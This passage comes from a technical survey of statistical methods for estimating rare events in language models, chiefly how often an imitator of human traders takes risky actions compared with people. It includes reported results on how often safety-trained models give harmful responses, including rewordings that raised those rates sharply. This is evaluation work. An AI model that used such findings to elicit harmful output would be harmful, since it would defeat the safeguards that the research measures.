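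A family of proposals can also be too simple for the event. Suppose that an imitator places 20 orders, each a purchase or a sale with equal probability, and the event is that all 20 go the same way. This has probability $2/2^{20}$, about two in a million. If every proposal uses a single probability $v$ of buying, the best fit to the event is $v=0.5$, which is the imitator itself and so gives no improvement. If the early batches happen to favour buying, the search may settle at $v=0.95$. Then 36 per cent of draws are all purchases, but a run of 20 sales has a probability of about $10^{-26}$. The estimate will settle at half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show that the other half is missing. If sales had made up 99 per cent of the event, the estimate would have been a hundred times too low. A mixture of a buying proposal and a selling proposal would fix this, but the investigator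 would have to know that the event can happen in both ways.

More flexible proposal families need more data to fit. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) points out that fitting the mean and covariance of a normal proposal takes many samples when there are many variables, even if those samples can be drawn from a good proposal. A normal proposal over 1,000 variables has about 500,000 numbers to fit, and a language model has far more parameters than that.

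### From single tokens to whole responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes rare-event estimation in language models as still at an early stage. Wu and Hilton (2024) started this work with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied transformers of one, two and four layers that always produced their top-ranked next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters and Spanish words. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked 256 target tokens that the model produced with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls to estimate those probabilities.

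One version of importance sampling makes input tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's score. It refines the proposal over many rounds but treats each position separately. A second version takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. In tests, the first version did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because combinations matter more in larger models.

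Both versions beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The better extrapolation method split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different samples, which turned $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. This works to the extent that the parts are independent. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it does not require finding an example of the event. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but that output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

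The comparison is a better guide to which method is best than to how accurate any of them would be in use. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. An investigator checking a new imitator would have no true probabilities to fit such a formula to. The setting also differs, since an imitator can respond to the same context in many ways and its responses are usually longer than one token.

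In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's whole response to a fixed input was harmful. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and used another model to judge the responses. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable response was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

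The proposals were copies of each model with shifted internal activations, which made the behaviour more common. The copies differed in how strong the shift was, how far into the response it lasted and how much of the original model was blended back in. Angell and colleagues drew responses from a random assortment of copies, weighted the harmful ones, and selected the copy with the lowest value of

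$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(a_i)\,\mathbf{1}_A(a_i)\,\log g_v(a_i).$$

This is the refitting step of the cross-entropy method without the temporary thresholds, which weren't needed because some of the copies already produced the event often. They chose the copy using a tenth of the requests, then used it for all of them. When they varied the strength of the shift, the selected copy had the smallest error for every model.

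The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer draws than the 10,000 plain samples they were compared with, and the results matched. Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. The agreement is weaker evidence at that level than it appears, because 10,000 plain samples of a one-in-10,000 event contain one instance on average and none 37 per cent of the time. The comparison also left out requests for which the plain estimate was zero. If the true rate is one in 100,000, any plain estimate that was kept is at least ten times too high. Some reported estimates are far smaller, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$ for the model Phi-4, and there was nothing to check them against.

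The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer of an imitator has. The estimate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the estimate cannot fall much below one in 10,000, however many samples the investigator takes, because importance sampling measures how often the judge flags a response.

### Training the proposal

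Yang and colleagues went further and trained the proposal's weights. They start from an identity that splits the cost of a proposal into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of its draws that fall in the event and $g_A$ its distribution among those draws. Then the number of draws $n$ for a relative error $e$ satisfies

$$n\,e^2=\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2(g^*\|g_A)}{r}.$$

The first part comes from draws that miss the event, and the second comes from drawing some ways of reaching it too rarely. For the final proposal in the ten-order example, the two parts are 0.54 and 1.98.

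Because the event is binary and gives training no signal to work with, Yang and colleagues train on a substitute score. If the event is that a given word appears, the substitute is the average log-probability of that word at every position, which training can raise long before the word appears. A KL penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model, and the training procedure strengthens it when the importance weights become too uneven. A substitute that covers more than the event requires extra samples, but one that covers only part of the event is worse because the proposal may never sample the rest.

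Tests of the method covered 319 events, with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. In most, a particular word had to appear in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three words together, or text that a simple classifier would rate as profane.

The single-word events were convenient because their true rates can be found without any proposal. For each ordinary output $a$ of length $L$, one adds up the model's probability of producing the word $t$ at each position where it has not yet appeared:

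$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} M(t\,|\,x,a_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[t\notin a_{<\ell}].$$

The average of this sum over many outputs is exactly the probability that the word appears. Every output contributes something, even if the word never appears in it. With about a million outputs, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of $4\times10^{-9}$ with a relative error of 0.74 per cent. Counting occurrences would take more than four trillion outputs to reach the same precision. They used this estimate only to check their own method, but it is the better choice for an imitator whenever a single token identifies the worrying action, such as a command to sell everything.

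For 50-token outputs and rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the trained proposals needed about 1,100 draws to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95 per cent of the time. Plain sampling needed 92 million. For rates in this range, the saving in computing time was more than 800-fold at every output length, including the cost of training. For more common events the training is not worth it. The results for three words in a fixed order, within ten tokens, show where the balance tips:

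| True rate | Plain draws | Draws from trained proposal | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

The number of plain draws needed is always about three divided by the rate. The rule of three applies again because Yang and colleagues count an estimate of zero as a complete failure.

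A factor of ten is a loose standard for checking an imitator. If the true overstatement ratio is 10, a tenfold error in $m$ could produce an estimated ratio of 1 or 100, even if investigators knew $h$ perfectly. The savings in draws shrink as the standard tightens, and the published comparisons stop at a factor of about three. The savings were also smaller when the three words could come in any order, at most 196-fold compared with 2,090-fold for a fixed order, because such an event can happen in more ways and a proposal has to cover all of them.

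The cross-entropy method did much worse in the same tests. When it trained the model's weights using the standard importance weights, it barely made the events more common. Two events with rates of about $10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ each came up once in 64,000 draws from the final proposals. Without the importance weights, training concentrated on the few high-scoring outputs it had already seen, and the estimates were far too low, much as in the unweighted version of the ten-order example. A variant that searched over shifts to the model's activations or output scores achieved large savings for some ten-token events, but none for 50-token events with rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. Yang and colleagues also tried generating many outputs in parallel and repeatedly copying the most promising beginnings. Averaged over ten events, this was slightly less efficient than plain sampling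 because most of the copies descended from a few beginnings.

Trained proposals had an advantage in these tests because the substitute scores matched the events almost perfectly. The errors grew when Yang and colleagues applied a proposal trained on one word to events that also involved other words. Nobody has yet shown similar savings for an event that is hard to describe, since checking the savings would require knowing the event's true probability.

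### Sampling by small changes

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoided building a proposal model. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one output to the next by small random changes. Each step cuts the current text at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If the new text has score $S'$ and the old one had score $S$, the chain accepts the change with probability

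$$\min\left(1,\;e^{\,b(S'-S)}\right),$$

where $b$ is the strength of the bias towards high scores. The rule takes this form for outputs of fixed length. The model's own probabilities cancel out of it, so the basic version works even for someone who can only request outputs. Over many steps, the chain visits each text in proportion to $M(a|x)\,e^{bS(a)}$. Dorman and colleagues ran chains at ten strengths in each direction and combined them with some ordinary samples to reconstruct the unbiased distribution of scores.

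Dorman and colleagues used TinyStories-8M, a very small language model trained on simple children's stories, and one of their scores was a standard index of reading difficulty. They generated about 400 million tokens with the chains and about as many by plain sampling. The chains reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could, and gave much narrower error bars in the tails. But the estimates had not fully converged. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the tail probabilities by nearly their full value, and the researchers trust these only to the right order of magnitude.

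Yang and colleagues tested the same approach on five of their single-word events, using 1.38 times the compute needed to train a proposal and draw 128 samples from it. The chains gave estimates of $6.0\times10^{-4}$ for a true rate of $6.2\times10^{-4}$ and $7.4\times10^{-6}$ for a true rate of $1.1\times10^{-5}$. For the three rarest events, with rates from $1.8\times10^{-6}$ down to $1.4\times10^{-8}$, the word never appeared in 128,000 texts. Estimates from the trained proposals were within about 40 per cent of the true rate for all five events.

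The two sets of results are compatible. A text can become harder to read one phrase at a time, but a rare word is either present or absent, so a chain that makes random changes may never produce it. Dorman and colleagues themselves say that events of this kind need a substitute score that varies smoothly. The test by Yang and colleagues was also somewhat unfavourable to the chains, because it used the same ten bias strengths for every event. On the two events that the chains did find, these biases made the word only about two and six times as common as in ordinary output, so stronger biases might have worked better.

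### Extrapolating from blended models

Another shortcut is to estimate the rate without observing the event in the imitator. Researchers blend the imitator with an altered copy in which the event is common, measure the rate at several blends where the event is easy to count, and extrapolate to the pure imitator. If the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line, a few hundred outputs per blend may be enough.

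Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation does not correct for the difference between proposal and imitator, and it relies on the trend continuing. Suppose that an imitator of human traders takes on dangerous risk through options once in 50,000 decisions and by borrowing once in two million. If the altered copy nearly always borrows, borrowing will account for most of the events in the blends where they are common enough to count. Extrapolating from those blends will give a rate of about one in two million, roughly 40 times below the true rate. Extrapolation may still be a way to decide, with little computation, which contexts need a proper estimate.

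### When the event is high-scoring and rare for people

A judge can decide, though not always correctly, whether a response is harmful. It is harder to tell whether an action belongs to the tail event $A$. Checking that the action has high utility is easy, but whether it is unusual for people depends on $H(a|x)$, which nobody can compute.

If an action counted as unusual only when the imitator's own probability $M(a|x)$ was low, the check would exclude the actions it is meant to find, because an overstated action is one to which the imitator gives too much probability. For example, when Dorman and colleagues pushed TinyStories-8M towards text that was hard to read, some of the highest-scoring stories broke down into one syllable repeated dozens of times. They note that no person would write this, yet the model gave it a high probability. A judge model trained on human data might make the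 same mistake as the imitator.

A safer course is to define $A$ by a rule that applies equally to people and to the imitator, such as "the trader puts more than half the fund into one position". Investigators can look through high-scoring outputs for candidates, write the rule, and then use human trials to measure how rare the action is. They need fresh samples to estimate $m$, because if they chose an action for coming up surprisingly often in one batch, its frequency in that batch will tend to be too high.

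In other ways, this event is easier to handle than harm. Utility is usually a graded score, so the cross-entropy method can move toward higher scores in steps. Every action in $A$ has high utility by definition, so a search guided by utility targets a region that contains the whole event, although it can still concentrate on one part of that region. The agents described earlier that maximise a reward with a KL penalty could also serve as proposals, since in the ideal case they reweight the imitator's outputs in the same way as Dorman and colleagues' chains.

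A quantilizer built on the imitator also limits how rare an event investigators need to measure. If it is acceptable for a 0.01-quantilizer to take an action once in 100,000 decisions, they need to measure $m$ only down to one in ten million. If the action lies wholly in the top 1 per cent by utility, they need to examine closely only 10,000 of every million outputs.

All of this applies to a single context, but $m$ is an average over the contexts in $D$. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful responses. The estimated rate of these responses often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the most effective rewording. If one context in 100,000 had a rate of 19 per cent and all the others had a rate of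 one in ten million, that context would account for 95 per cent of $m$, and a study of 1,000 randomly chosen contexts would almost certainly miss it.

The computing time needed per context therefore depends on how many contexts one proposal can serve. Yang and colleagues trained a new proposal for each event, which took about 45 minutes for Gemma-2 with ten-token outputs. Training one for each of 1,000 contexts would take a month on one processor. Angell and colleagues used a single altered copy for all 313 requests, and their estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests were enough to predict how high the worst rates would be among the other 70 per cent.

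## Where should the expensive human trials go?

The human rate $h$ is harder to measure than the imitator's rate $m$, because investigators can neither sample from an altered copy of a person nor compute $H(a|x)$. Paying people a bonus for taking risks would make risky actions more common, but nobody would know by what factor, so investigators could not correct the estimate for it.

Investigators do control the context. If traders take dangerous positions mainly after heavy losses, a study can put far more participants in that situation than would ordinarily face it, and then give each of their actions less weight. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) work under the same restriction in *Needle in a Haystack*, where they can choose which items human annotators label but cannot bias the answers.

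### Weighting contexts instead of actions

Let $g(x)$ be the distribution from which a study draws its contexts. In each of $n$ trials, the investigators draw a context $x_i$ from $g$, place a randomly chosen person in it, and set $y_i$ to 1 if the person takes a tail action and 0 if not. They then estimate the human rate by

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\frac{D(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Since a person in context $x$ takes a tail action with probability $h(x)$, the expected value of each term is

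$$\sum_x g(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{g(x)}\,h(x) = \sum_x D(x)\,h(x) = h.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as $g$ gives some probability to every context in which people might take a tail action. The weights contain no human probabilities.

Investigators don't need a formula for $D(x)$ either. They can draw contexts from a log of real use and keep each one with a probability $k(x)$ that they choose. The ratio $D(x)/g(x)$ is then $K/k(x)$, where $K$ is the average of $k(x)$ over the log. Computing $K$ takes no human trials.

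To find the best $g$, we need the variance. Since $y_i$ is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{D(x)^2\,h(x)}{g(x)} - h^2\right).$$

Only the sum depends on $g$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives it a lower limit:

$$\Big(\sum_x D(x)\sqrt{h(x)}\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_x \frac{D(x)\sqrt{h(x)}}{\sqrt{g(x)}}\,\sqrt{g(x)}\Big)^2 \le \sum_x\frac{D(x)^2\,h(x)}{g(x)}\;\sum_x g(x).$$

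The last factor is 1, and the two sides are equal when $g(x)$ is proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$. This is the best way to choose contexts, and it leaves a variance of

$$\frac1n\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}_D\big[\sqrt{h(x)}\,\big]\big)^2 - h^2\Big).$$

In *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, Chen and Choe (2017) prove a more general version for simulators whose output is partly random. They wanted to estimate how often wind turbines fail without running a computationally intensive simulation too many times.

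If people are 100 times as likely to take the action in one context as in another, the study should favour the riskier context by a factor of only ten, the square root of 100, even though the ideal proposal for an imitator's actions has no square root. Favouring it by the full factor of 100 means using $g(x)=D(x)h(x)/h$. If people have some chance of taking the action in every context, the variance is then $(h-h^2)/n$, the same as for plain sampling. The study would record many more tail actions, but an occasional one from a context that it seldom used would carry a very large weight.

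The square root is there because a person's behavior is still random after the investigators choose a context. If the context fully determined what a person did, $h(x)$ would always be 0 or 1, the square root would make no difference, and sampling from the best $g$ would give an estimate with zero variance.

### Replaying the imitator's tail actions

The best $g$ depends on $h(x)$, which nobody knows before the study, so investigators need a guess. The imitator can provide one, because its developers trained it to act as people do and its own rate $m(x)$ is cheap to measure. The simplest recipe has four steps:

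1. Draw contexts from $D$ and run the imitator once in each.
2. Keep the contexts in which the imitator took a tail action.
3. Put a person in each of these contexts, without revealing what the imitator did, and record whether they take a tail action.
4. Divide each result, 1 or 0, by $m(x)$ and take the average.

A context passes the second step with probability $m(x)$, so the human trials use contexts in proportion to $D(x)m(x)$. Dividing by $m$ makes these proportions sum to one, which gives $g(x)=D(x)m(x)/m$ and a weight of $D(x)/g(x)=m/m(x)$. Dividing the estimate of $h$ by $m$ then leaves

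$$\widehat{h/m} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{y_i}{m(x_i)}, \qquad\text{with expected value}\quad \frac1m\sum_{x:\,m(x)>0}D(x)\,h(x).$$

A person's tail action counts as 2 in a context where the imitator takes tail actions 50 per cent of the time, and as 10 where the imitator takes them 10 per cent of the time. An average of 1 means that people take tail actions as often as the imitator does over these contexts, while an average of 0.01 means that the imitator overstates the human rate a hundredfold.

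Suppose that an imitator takes a certain action 10 per cent of the time in 0.1 per cent of contexts, and never in the others. Its overall rate $m$ is then $10^{-4}$. Finding 300 contexts in which it took the action requires about three million runs, or about 42 hours at Gemma-2's speed in the earlier timings. Investigators then put one person in each of the 300 contexts, and nobody takes the action.

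None of the 300 people took the action, so by the rule of three the human rate in these contexts is probably below 1 per cent. These make up 0.1 per cent of all contexts, so they contribute at most $0.001\times0.01=10^{-5}$ to $h$. They contribute $10^{-4}$ to $m$, so the imitator overstates the human rate there by a factor of at least ten. At ten minutes each, the 300 trials take 50 hours. With plain sampling, only one participant in 1,000 would face one of these contexts, so showing that $h$ is below $10^{-5}$ would take about 300,000 trials without an event, or 25 years of full-time work. If three people had taken the action, the estimate of $h/m$ would be $3\times10/300=0.1$.

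The 300 trials don't cover the other 99.9 per cent of contexts. If people sometimes take the action there, $h$ is higher than the replay estimates and the overall ratio $m/h$ is lower. Any bias from leaving out those contexts therefore makes the overall ratio look too high.

The narrower comparison may be more useful for a quantilizer, which chooses among the actions available in one context and so gains no protection from what people do in others. Suppose people take the action as often as the imitator overall, but always in different contexts. The overall ratio would be 1, even though the imitator was wrong in every context where it took the action.

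### Estimating the weights

The fourth step requires the imitator's rate, $m(x)$, for every context in which a person took a tail action. If $m(x)$ is too hard to calculate, investigators can estimate it from repeated runs, but they must leave out the run that selected the context. Suppose that $m(x)$ is 0.1 per cent and the estimate comes from 100 runs, including the one that selected the context. At least one of the 100 runs is then a tail action, so the estimate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the true rate. A human tail action in that context will count for at most a tenth of what it should, and the imitator will look worse than it is.

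Fresh runs remove this bias but introduce another. In 100 fresh runs, an imitator with a rate of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of producing no tail action, which would make the weight infinite. Even when no estimate is zero, dividing by a noisy estimate makes the average weight too high. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, the average weight is 13.3 instead of 10. The estimated human rate is then too high, which hides some of the overstatement.

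Investigators can avoid both problems by rerunning the imitator in the same context until it takes another tail action. The number of runs this takes, including the last, averages exactly $1/m(x)$, so they can use that number as the weight. They need this count only for contexts in which a person took a tail action, because the other trials contribute zero. Using a single count roughly doubles the variance of the final estimate when $m(x)$ is small. Averaging ten counts reduces the extra variance to about 10 per cent.

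A second difficulty is that the replay samples contexts in proportion to $m(x)$, not its square root. Language models give nearly every output some probability, so $m(x)$ is rarely zero. Suppose that the imitator in the example takes the action once in a billion decisions in the other 99.9 per cent of contexts. About one replayed context in 100,000 will come from this group, and a human tail action there would count as a billion. A study of 300 people will almost certainly record no such action, so in practice it measures only the remaining 0.1 per cent of contexts. Investigators can make this limit explicit by setting a minimum value of $m(x)$ in advance and restricting their conclusion to contexts above it.

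If they can estimate $m(x)$ for every context they draw, they can instead keep each context with probability $\sqrt{m(x)}$. In the example, about 9 per cent of the trials would take place in contexts where the imitator almost never acts. A human tail action in those contexts would have a weight of about 11 in the estimate of $h$, compared with 0.0011 in the other contexts. Sampling this way is the best possible design if the imitator's rate exceeds the human rate by the same factor in every context, because a constant factor does not change the proportions.

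When $m$ is too low to find enough contexts by running the imitator, investigators can run an altered copy that takes tail actions more often. They divide each result by the copy's tail-action rate in that context. The average of these values estimates $h$ divided by the copy's overall tail-action rate.

### When choosing contexts does not help

Plain sampling has a variance of about $h/n$ for a rare action. The best choice of contexts therefore reduces the number of trials by a factor of about

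$$\frac{h}{\big(\mathbb{E}_D\big[\sqrt{h(x)}\,\big]\big)^2}.$$

If people are equally likely to take the action in every context, this factor is 1. For example, traders might type an extra zero into about one in a million orders, whatever the market is doing. The best $g$ is then $D$ itself, and showing that the rate is below one in a million still takes three million trials.

The saving can be small even when the action is much more common in some contexts. In the following table, 0.1 per cent of contexts are risky, and the overall human rate is one in 100,000. The rows differ in the share of people's tail actions that occur in risky contexts. The rate is constant within the risky contexts and within the rest.

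| Share of people's tail actions in the risky 0.1% of contexts | Largest saving in trials | Trials for 10 per cent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 times | 10,000 |
| 99% | 58 times | 170,000 |
| 90% | 8.4 times | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 5.3 million |
| 0.1% (the same rate everywhere) | none | 10 million |

When 10 per cent of the tail actions occur in ordinary contexts, a study needs many trials in those contexts to measure that share accurately. Estimating how often people take the action overall can therefore require almost as many trials as plain sampling. A study still needs only a few trials to estimate how often people take the action in the contexts where the imitator does, as in the example with 300 trials.

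Chen and Choe propose using a pilot study to learn where the risk lies. They use ordinary sampling for some of the trials, fit a model of how the rate depends on the context, and draw the remaining contexts from the sampling distribution that is optimal under that model. If the model is correct, the best pilot size grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, where $n$ is the total number of trials. Their experiments used $2n^{2/3}$, which is 200 out of 1,000 trials. If the model has the wrong form, some of the excess variance remains however large the study is. A more flexible model avoids this, but they advise against using one with more than about four variables.

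The events in their main numerical tests had a probability of one half, so a pilot of 200 produced about 100 events. If the human rate were one in 100,000, a pilot of 200 people would have a 99.8 per cent chance of producing none. A study of rare human actions therefore needs another source for its first guess, such as the imitator.

If investigators can't identify riskier contexts from the imitator or a pilot, they have to look at what happens within the task. According to *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018), most methods for reducing the variance of a random simulator do this, for example by splitting a rare outcome into stages. A human study could similarly start people partway through a task.

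### Evidence from testing trained agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a method very close to the replay recipe, with trained agents in place of people. The tester chose the starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack, but could not control the remaining randomness. Failures were rare, so they trained a neural network to predict them from records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. They kept each starting condition with probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure rate.

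Estimating a simulated racing car's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 per cent of the time, took 750 runs instead of 11,000. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000. The number of runs fell by factors of about 14 and 34, well short of the factor of a thousand in the worked example, where the relevant contexts were known exactly. At ten minutes each, 15,000 human trials would still take about 15 months of full-time work.

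Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the agent from the exact starting conditions in which it had failed during training. Finding one failure this way took about 10,000 runs for the typical humanoid, compared with 110,000 for random testing and 33 for the trained predictor. But one of the five humanoids no longer failed in any of the old conditions, so they had to fall back on random testing. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the old conditions could occur in the test, and none of them produced a failure.

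Exact replay did badly there because the aim was to find a failure. In a check of an imitator, a replay in which nobody takes the action is informative because it shows that the imitator does something in those contexts that people rarely do, but it isn't evidence that people never take the action elsewhere. To find out whether they do, a predictor that generalises from the imitator's tail actions to similar contexts would be a better guide than the list of contexts alone.

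The method assumes that the weaker agents' failures are related to the final agent's. Uesato and colleagues point out that it does no harm if the predictions are all too high by the same factor. But they trained their predictor on earlier versions of the agent under test, and an imitator is not an earlier version of the person it imitates. It may take tail actions because of a quirk of wording that no person would notice.

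### Evidence from labelling

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they want to measure a classifier's accuracy but can afford only a few human labels. Each item to be labeled corresponds to a context, and its label corresponds to the person's action. Choosing which items to label for such a test is called active testing.

Marchant and Rubinstein's method is a form of adaptive importance sampling that labels items in batches. After each batch, it updates a model of how people are likely to label the remaining items and moves the sampling distribution towards the optimum, which reduces to $D(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$ for a simple rate. The estimate stays reliable in large samples because each label keeps the weight it had when the method selected the item.

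Marchant and Rubinstein tested it on seven data sets, including ones for card fraud and matching product records, with up to 3,381 negative items for each positive one. They used existing labels in place of human annotators to estimate a classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on all but one data set. On one set of product records, plain sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured informative items. When the classifier's own scores were accurate, a fixed sampling distribution did about as well as an adaptive one. Plain sampling was competitive when positives were less rare.

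The simulated annotators always gave the same label to the same item, so a perfect guide would give an estimate with zero variance. Measuring human actions is harder because people act differently in the same context, and no choice of contexts can remove that variation.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) studied image categories that made up no more than 0.1 per cent of a data set. Its method alternates between labelling a batch of images and refitting a curve that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities. It matched the accuracy of competing methods with as few as a tenth of the labels, and its advantage was greatest below 300 labels. A human study could likewise refit a curve from $m(x)$ to $h(x)$ after each batch of trials, provided some people had taken the action.

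To save more labels, Poms and colleagues at first sampled only from the images with the highest classifier scores and widened the range later. This missed some low-scoring positives, but they found that the reduction in variance far outweighed the slight bias. The replay recipe makes a similar trade by leaving out contexts in which the imitator almost never acts. When checking an imitator, though, those contexts could account for most of $h$.

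They also found that labels chosen for one classifier worked well for others, with at most twice the squared error of labels chosen specifically for those classifiers. Human trials should be reusable too, since $h$ does not depend on the imitator. If developers retrain an imitator, they can keep the old trials and their weights, and run new trials only in contexts where the new version takes tail actions and the old trials had little coverage.

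The savings are smaller for more common errors. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to measure the loss of image classifiers on two simpler data sets, and about half as many on a harder one. Their weights also account for annotators labeling each item only once.

Kossen and colleagues advise against using the model under test to choose its own test items. In one experiment, choosing images by the model's uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling, because the model was confident in some of its mistakes. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, was the best guide in that experiment because it made different mistakes. Using an imitator to choose contexts for human trials has the same weakness, since this will miss contexts where the imitator wrongly gives the action almost no probability. Investigators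 could also include contexts in which a differently trained imitator took the action.

### Recent work on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to select which texts to label for testing a language model. This typically reduced the error of the estimated loss by 25 to 50 per cent. The second model needed only a few labelled examples in its prompt and could be a tenth of the size of the model under test.

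Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that this approach did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers to exam questions. The second model sometimes gave a low sampling probability to questions that were hard for the tested model. When one of these questions was sampled, its large weight dominated the estimate. They therefore divided the questions into five groups, or strata, according to how much the second model's answers varied, and sampled at random within each group, so that all the questions in a group had the same weight.

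They based the number of labels per group on a rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If group $s$ contains a share $D_s$ of contexts and people take the action there at rate $h_s$, the best number of trials is proportional to

$$D_s\sqrt{h_s(1-h_s)}.$$

For a rare action, this is almost the same as the square-root rule for single contexts. Liu and colleagues needed 15 to 28 per cent fewer labels than random sampling. In one comparison, even an ideal allocation that used all the true answers reduced the squared error by only 17 per cent on average. Savings of this size are typical when errors are common and spread across all groups, as in the lower rows of the table above.

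Grouping contexts by $m(x)$ would also suit a human study, because one badly estimated rate could no longer give a single trial an enormous weight. It is also a demanding baseline. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of active sampling changed when it was compared with simple grouping by the same automatic scores instead of with random sampling. The paper recommends making this comparison and counting any labels used in a pilot. Many published savings are measured against random sampling, so they may exaggerate what more complicated methods add.

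Other recent methods also use predictions to adjust the final estimate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) predicts each item's loss with a model that takes little compute to run, centres these predictions on their average over the whole pool, and subtracts them from the measured losses. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) updates its predictions as labels arrive and uses these predictions both to choose items and to adjust the estimate.

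This kind of adjustment would hardly help with rare human actions. Even a perfect prediction of $h(x)$ leaves it uncertain which people will take the action, so it lowers the relevant part of the variance only from $h(x)$ to $h(x)(1-h(x))$. If people take the action at most 1 per cent of the time in any context, the adjustment can remove at most 1 per cent of the variance. For rare actions, nearly all the benefit of a good prediction comes from using it to choose the contexts for the trials.

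### Using these methods in practice

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used a similar method every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It samples items based on their view counts and risk scores from an existing safety model, and a language model labels the sample. The risk scores affect only which items are sampled, and the weights correct for this. A small constant added to each score gives every item a chance of being sampled.

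Pinterest samples in proportion to the risk score, not its square root. In simulations, exponents between about 0.5 and 2 worked reasonably well, but higher ones were much worse. This suggests that a human study would not need the exact best exponent, which depends on how accurate the scores are.

As with the judge models, false positives can outnumber real cases of a rare event. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about half of the recorded violations are false. Choosing risky contexts can reduce this problem. Suppose that the coders in a human study wrongly record a tail action once in 10,000 trials. With plain sampling and a true rate of one in 100,000, the estimate would be about 11 times the true rate. If all the tail actions occurred in 0.1 per cent of contexts, at a rate of 1 per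 cent, and the study used only those contexts, the estimate would be only about 1 per cent too high.

This calculation assumes that coding errors are no more common in the chosen contexts than in others, which may not be true. At Pinterest, most of the items the labeller wrongly flagged were borderline cases. Berrada and colleagues found that their method failed on one data set because many labels were wrong. Of the 45 items that the tested model predicted least well, 75 per cent had an incorrect label. A human study that focuses on contexts where an action is likely will also include more actions that are hard to classify, so investigators should have several people check each recorded tail action.

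The choice of contexts could also change how people behave. The weights correct for how often each context comes up, but they assume that $h(x)$ is the same in the study as in ordinary use. In a related effect, people who look for particular cases in data tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reduced these misses by giving feedback with a balance of positive and negative cases. A trader who faces ten market crashes in an afternoon may become more careful, or more reckless, than one who faces a crash once in a career. Giving each participant only one risky context, perhaps among several ordinary ones, would reduce this effect, but the 300 trials in the example would then require 300 people instead of 30 people completing ten each.

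## Which rare-event methods work when a person's probabilities cannot be computed?

Choosing contexts by how often the imitator takes a rare action saves few human trials when people take that action in all kinds of ordinary situations. Splitting and Markov chain Monte Carlo with people instead use what people do within a task. Neither needs a value for $H(a|x)$, because investigators only record how far people get (splitting) or which of two options they pick (Markov chain Monte Carlo).

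### Splitting an event into stages

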